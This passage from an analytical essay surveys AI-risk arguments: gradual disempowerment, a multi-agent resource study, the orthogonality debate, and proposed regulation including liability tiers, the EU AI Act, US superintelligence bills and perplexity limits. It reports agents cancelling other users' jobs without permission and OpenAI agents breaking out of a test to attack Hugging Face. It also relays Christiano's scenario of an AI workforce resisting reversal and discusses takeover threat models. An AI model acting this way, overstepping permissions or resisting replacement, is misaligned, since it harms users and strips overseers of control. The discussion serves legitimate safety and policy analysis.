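Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence even if nobody wanted that to happen. They say today's economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these systems can't work without people, so they have had to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative.

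AI that does people's work better and more cheaply would remove institutions' need for people. People's deliberate influence would then weaken too, since a strike achieves little if the employer can manage without the strikers. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI would pursue the rewards more efficiently. Problems would also spread, because companies can use money to influence governments, and governments can shape culture. In the end people couldn't command meaningful resources or affect outcomes, and might struggle even to feed themselves.

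In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income, and with it the spending from which companies learn what people want. Wages might be a misleading warning sign. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, AI takes over every task within a fixed time, and wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

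Governments that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens, and AI could have a similar effect. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages, and decades later collects $300 billion, only $15 billion of it from wages. Its citizens may have better hospitals, but the share of its revenue that depends on their work has fallen from 60% to 5%. If the government has also automated its police and army, no officer is left who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but it could outlast them if AIs kept spreading it.

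Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state for their income just as the state stops depending on them. Ngo had been more hopeful about inequality. He credited most moral progress to the consciences of people in power, backed by public opinion, more than to the bargaining position of the people they helped, and noted that Britain ended the slave trade at great expense. But Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

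History can't settle this, because even the most generous past elites needed most people to work. If Ngo is right, people might be treated well after their labour loses its value but still have very little influence, a condition Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

The argument has other weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Evidence that AI is replacing people is also partial so far. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a finding that job losses are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly substitutes for people, while employment is stable or growing where AI mostly supports their judgement.

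Gradual loss of human influence would be hard to detect if it had begun. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that each handover to an AI agent can look reasonable and remain well controlled, and that companies barely register losses such as the dignity of work. Researchers also don't yet have a precise definition to test against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment even within the armed forces alone.

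### One agent for each person

Kulveit and colleagues stress that a society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system does what its own user asked. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested something similar on a small scale in *Worse Together*. They gave groups of simulated users a shared resource that couldn't satisfy everyone. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served the whole group. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other.

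The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a deadline, urgent patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, and people sharing a food order or a booking. The researchers ran most scenarios 20 times per arrangement, using up to five leading models. The table compares the coordinator with teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one.

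| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For food orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request but often hadn't read it before paying.

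Agents in larger teams were also more passive. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did. Communication didn't always help teams succeed. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams had a success rate of 81% without messages and 70% with them, in the episodes that both kinds of team ran.

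Many of these failures were fixable. When the researchers told every clinic agent to book urgent patients the same day, finish the booking before ending the call, and act on information from relatives, Opus 5 teams rose to 95%, well above the coordinator. With computing budgets, adding an agent to lead the team and rank jobs by value beat using the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

The experiment is good evidence that giving everyone a capable agent doesn't guarantee good results for the group. It is much weaker evidence about disempowerment. Users set all the goals, each run was short, and Paliskara and colleagues compared teams with another AI, not with people working things out themselves. The lead agent also improved results by taking decisions away from the individual users' agents. Kulveit and colleagues worry about remedies like this, which solve one problem by making people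 depend more on something else.

### Which premises need breadth and which need agency

Breadth matters most to the claim that AI will replace people. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI competing with people across nearly all cognitive work, because people keep some bargaining power as long as employers and governments need them for something important. Thousands of narrow services could together provide that breadth if they left no gaps, although someone or something would have to build new ones as new kinds of work appeared. Christiano's scenario doesn't require AI to do every job, but it does require systems that understand people broadly enough to get around their objections.

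Kulveit and colleagues write that gradual loss of human influence doesn't need "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". They are right that no AI has to seek power or pursue any goal beyond its assigned task, so instrumental convergence plays no part. They are less convincing about autonomy. If AI only answered questions, companies would still need people to place orders and visit customers, and states would still need officers. Much of the competitive pressure they describe pushes organizations to let AI act without waiting for human approval.

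Some influence could still pass to question-answering systems, for instance if politicians voted for whatever an AI adviser recommended. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams outcompete other people while their work reflects human values less and less, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values without any autonomous AI.

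The loss is a permanent catastrophe only if it is also irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. If AI systems simply did their jobs, people who noticed the problem could decide to take the work back. This would be very expensive, particularly for a country acting alone, but possible.

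Christiano gave a stronger reason for irreversibility in an interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done. The AI workforce could also stop them from reversing the change, since almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them AIs, wouldn't want it reversed. An AI that resists replacement has goals that conflict with its users', so this version of the gradual argument relies on agency. Without such resistance, something else has to keep people from taking back control. A small group of humans who benefit from the system could use it against everyone else, as in Ngo's totalitarian case, or people could depend on the AIs too heavily to survive the switch.

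## Where arguments and laws run the two together

Ngo thought Christiano's whimper story was about narrow systems without agency until Christiano replied that it wasn't. The philosophers Müller and Cannon think a similar confusion undermines the standard argument that AI could end humanity (*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2021).

### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, and they give it two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). For example, a weak chess computer and a strong one have the same goal. If both premises are true, people may build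 a superintelligent AI that they can't control and that could have almost any final goal, which makes it an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because they think "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The same mistake would let someone argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Crows have black feathers, and the argument fails because "light" refers to weight in the first premise and color in the second.

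In the singularity claim, they argue, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind people have. Bostrom, for example, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, they argue, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. Expected utility theory and Legg and Hutter's measure also treat intelligence this way, with utilities or rewards that are set from outside and stay the same however intelligent the agent becomes.

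One repair is to use general intelligence in both premises. But people can think about their goals and give them up. Someone raised to count grains of sand might decide that it was a waste of a life. A mind far better than ours in nearly every domain should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that it could keep just any goal.

The argument could instead use instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo already pursues a fixed goal with superhuman skill, but it threatens nobody because it considers only Go moves. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that thinks beyond the game and realises it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. Müller and Cannon reply that this takes an ability to step outside the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep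 working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a Go program that could think like the general, and realise that it can't win once someone switches it off, would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" concludes that an AI limited enough to keep any goal is too limited to threaten humanity, and that an AI broad enough to do so could also question its goal.

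### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could hardly think of any mental skill that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees general intelligence as broad instrumental intelligence.

He discusses an imaginary AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It can ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If it expects to make a trillion by keeping its goal and a million by switching, it will keep its goal.

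The same reasoning can occasionally favour changing goals. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip AI adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip AI would change its goal at once, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Müller and Cannon also listed thoughts that a vastly improved AlphaGo supposedly could and couldn't have. They said it could decide to kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, but couldn't arrive at the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström distinguishes considering a thought from accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought a person can, but its intelligence would also help it reject false ones, such as the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means games won, killing everyone has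 zero utility when it doesn't change the number of wins, so the program would be right to reject the claim that the utility is negative.

Häggström concedes that his reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, but admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, since his paperclip example assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. He therefore treats the Tall Order as lowering the probability of catastrophe without removing it. Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not save us, because if the true morality counted only pleasure, an AI that obeyed it might replace people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

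### Whether the charge holds

Müller and Cannon also discussed their paper online with readers, many of them critical. One pointed out that most people who worry about superintelligence think it could escape control, not that it certainly would. Müller and Cannon agreed that they had meant "certainly" and that their argument perhaps didn't need it. Another reader offered AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal, as an agent with unlimited intelligence and a fixed goal. But AIXI cannot revise its rewards, so it doesn't show an agent reflecting on its goal and keeping it.

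Someone else argued that people mostly revise intermediate goals. A man who gives up chocolate after reading about its fat content has only discovered that he cares more about being thin. Müller and Cannon replied that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and wondered whether an agent needs some immovable goal to judge anything at all. That is a large concession, because Häggström's paperclip AI keeps its goal for this reason. They still maintained that a threat to humanity would require a high degree of generality, which would rule out orthogonality.

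This objection fails as a charge of ambiguity. The danger requires an agent that can think of many different means, including ones its makers never considered. Such an agent could also think about its goal without having any reason to drop it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went far outside the test they were taking, but most were still trying to pass it. Some agents refused to take part, which is slight evidence for the other side, although they may have refused because of their training rather than moral insight.

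The paper does point towards a real gap between generality and agency. Bostrom's thesis is about the ways in which "possible agents can freely vary", but the singularity claim is about AI systems, some of which may not be agents. A question-answering system could count as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition and still have no final goal. The argument, like Ngo's version, therefore needs a separate premise that superintelligent AI will pursue goals. Müller and Cannon ask in passing whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would then be an existential risk, but leave both questions open. Häggström assumes an agent throughout, since he understands an AI's goals as whatever it acts towards.

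The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it can't tell us how common each one is. To estimate the risk, we need to know what goals AI training tends to produce.

### Three quicker inferences

People also reach conclusions about AI risk in a single step, and often leave out a premise about generality or agency.

One such inference is that superhuman skill must be harmless because superhuman game programs are. Müller and Cannon come close to it when they ask why AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which they call superintelligent, pose no existential risk. They stop short of it, ending with a warning that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people design or use it badly. The inference assumes that other skills are like skill at Go. But a Go program that improves still has only the legal moves to choose from,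 whereas a system that gets better at hacking can enter more computers, each of which gives it new things to do. Game programs are therefore good evidence that skill alone doesn't create affordances, but poor evidence about skills, such as hacking, that do.

Another argument is that language models are safe because they have no goals. The investor Marc Andreessen argued along these lines in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), although he was writing about AI in general. AI, he wrote, "doesn't have goals" and doesn't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive. But a Go program isn't alive either, and it still plays to win. An untuned language model may have no goals, but that makes it safe only if nobody gives it a goal and it can't help anyone do harm without one. The physicist Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that users give ChatGPT a goal each time it does a task.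 The shop owner's script also supplied a goal, and a fraudster can use a convincing letter even if the model that wrote it has no goals.

The third inference is that catastrophe is far off because artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. This is reasonable if he meant only a robot uprising, but it is reassuring about AI catastrophes in general only if nothing short of AGI could cause one. A biological model with no abilities outside its field could contribute to a catastrophe, and so could a satellite warning system connected directly to missiles.

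The claim that AGI is far off has also become hard to defend. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But people who conclude from this that catastrophe must be near are making a similar mistake in the other direction, because a system could meet Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI without ever acting on its own.

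### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre builds agency into the term AGI by reading the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reserves "full AGI" for systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to performance. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three, and he wants the law to push developers towards systems that lack at least one.

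His main tool is liability. Developers of systems that are strong in all three would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. He gives an example of each: a trustworthy but limited personal assistant, a driverless car, and a highly capable general system that is largely incapable of independent action.

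He also proposes five tiers of regulation.

| Tier | Which systems | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | Possibly approval before release, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration before training; an approved safety case and independent audits before release |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval before training; before release, a guaranteed limit on the risk and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
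| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the limit |

A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

Keeping the three properties apart lets a regulator see which one a system lacks, whereas counting them puts very different systems in the same tier. For example, an expert driverless car is strong in autonomy and intelligence, and a passive system with expert knowledge of every science is strong in generality and intelligence, so both belong in tier 2. The car might run someone over, while the passive system might explain how to make a pathogen. Aguirre partly recognises this in a note, where he says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That exception concerns misuse, and his scheme fits loss of control much better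 because the combination of properties matters for that risk.

To count as passive, a system must also have very little ability to act even after modest modification, and adding a short script is a very modest one. Aguirre rated GPT-4 as weak in autonomy, which was fair, since the early scripts that ran it in a loop usually got stuck. A model from late 2026 could work for many hours in a similar loop, so a general expert that only answers questions might belong in tier 3 as soon as anyone could easily write the script. He acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous, and suggests training such systems to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. Without measures like these, fewer general systems fit in his tier 2 than it seems.

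The limit on computing power may not help much either. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a tenth of the training limit, to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The totals under Aguirre's rules could be higher, because he would also count the computing that went into preparing data and into any larger model the new one learned from. He expected better algorithms to make such limits less useful over time.

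### The European Union's two definitions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses autonomy in one definition and generality in another. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings. This definition covers more than agents, because a system needs only some independence from human involvement and its objectives can be implicit. Software that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs qualifies. A classic computer worm is far more autonomous but probably doesn't qualify, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote.

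The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers must provide documentation about these models. They must also assess and reduce serious risks from any model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which regulators presume once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Agency matters much less in the Act. An annex lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors the European Commission considers when deciding whether a model below that threshold also poses systemic risk.

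The Act's extra duties for powerful models therefore depend mainly on breadth and size. A model that only returns text and one that runs a company's servers start with the same presumption if their training used equal amounts of computing. A sensible reason is that the two may be the same model, and its developer often can't know what customers will connect it to. The Act deals with those uses separately, with strict rules for AI in areas such as hiring, whether the system is broad or narrow.

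The definition also leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before they put them on the market. This exemption makes sense for a chatbot, which can't do much harm before it has users, but less sense for an agent, which can break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Aguirre objects more broadly that the Act restricts what companies deploy in Europe but does nothing to stop anyone developing AGI.

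### A ban with two tests

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in the US Congress in September 2026. Under their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI counts as superintelligent if it passes either of two tests. The breadth test covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The takeover test covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

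The bill's breadth test doesn't mention agency, so the bill would ban a system that answered every question as well as a human expert but never did anything else. Yet *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans can't control. Sanders made the same connection in an interview with the Associated Press, when he asked whether people want a superintelligence that could act independently once it became smarter than they are. His defenders could say that a system with such abilities would need only a scaffold to act. That is a good argument for regulating the system, but it applies less well if a company keeps the system on its own computers and never connects it to anything.

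The level of the bill's capability threshold also matters. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the threshold as exceeding human cognitive ability, whereas the wording in the sponsors' summary is "match or exceed". If matching an ordinary adult across many subjects is enough, the bill may make some products already on sale illegal.

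The takeover test, by contrast, depends on agency and sets no minimum breadth, so it would cover Sotala's case of a system with a single crucial capability. But nobody can safely run the full test, so a regulator would have to infer the result from tests of separate skills such as hacking and persuasion.

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which requires neither breadth nor agency. A narrow program that only found faster ways to train neural networks could qualify, and so could a question-answering system that gave researchers excellent advice. Another trait is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The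 sponsors have said that current models can do both, so Reason argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading systems. The sponsors may accept this, because they also want to pause the development of advanced AI. But the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which is a good reason to define the traits precisely.

An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing programme under the Secretary of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to examine systems that work alone for long stretches, think at least as well as people in most fields, and might rewrite themselves to escape human control. On that description, a system must have all three properties to be covered, much as in Aguirre's definition of full AGI.

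The two bills would make more sense if they swapped approaches. A testing programme that covers too many systems wastes some time and money, so it can reasonably include any system with one worrying property. A ban that covers too many systems deprives people of useful products and may send some to prison, so there is a stronger case for requiring several properties together.

### A limit on prediction

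AI companies have also started to propose limits. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Brockman and Altman suggest using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

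Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every fragment of a word), and the score depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *n* words that actually came:

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set perplexity without safeguards.

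Perplexity is attractive as a measure of breadth. People write about nearly everything, so a model has to know a lot of chemistry to predict a chemistry paper and a lot of law to predict a contract. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, perplexity combines many abilities in one number, but researchers can calculate it, and a system can score well without acting.

For the same reason, perplexity is a poor measure of agency. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how well its base models, meaning untuned ones, predict text. Connecting a model to a scaffold that can run programs and send email does not change its perplexity.

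Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures four days after the proposal and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. To game the measure, a company could leave certain kinds of text out of a model's early training, record a poor score, and add the text later.

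The objection about reinforcement learning is the most important for loss of control, because developers use this training to make models better at long tasks. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its model better at acting without making it better at predicting text. The limit might then produce systems with somewhat less knowledge but much more agency. A second limit, based on something like METR's time horizon, would help for as long as METR can measure it.

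### The running examples under each rule

The table applies these rules to the five systems introduced at the start. Several entries are judgements about wording that no court or regulator has interpreted.

| Rule | Drug-molecule model | Computer worm | Go program | Question-answering system | 2026 software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers by autonomy, generality and intelligence | Tier 1 | Tier 1, if it counts as AI | Tier 1 | Tier 2, or 3 if a script could easily make it an agent | Tier 3 |
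| EU: AI system | Yes, unless it is only for scientific research | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: general-purpose model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, because of the model inside it |
| US ban: breadth test | No | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| US ban: takeover test | No | No | No | No | Probably not yet |
| US ban: precursor traits | No | Only if it counts as AI | No | Probably | Yes |
| US testing bill: all three properties | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
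| Perplexity limit | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, with the same score if it uses the same model |

The question-answering system and the software agent get the same result under the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, the breadth test and the perplexity limit, although only the agent can act. Anyone worried mainly about loss of control would want a rule that treats them differently, but someone worried about misuse might be content with these rules, because both systems can give dangerous advice.

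Few of the rules in the table apply to the drug-molecule model, even though its inventors showed how easily it could propose nerve agents. An exception like the one for virology would be the simplest way to include it. Its omission matters less because the Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibits making such weapons, whether a person or a model designed them.

Existing law covers the worm too. In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Tappan Morris under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He appealed, arguing that he hadn't meant to cause damage, but the court held that intending to get into computers without permission was enough. That reasoning works for a worm because its author chose to release a program that breaks into computers. It is much harder to apply when an agent breaks into a company's systems after its developers asked it only to pass a test.
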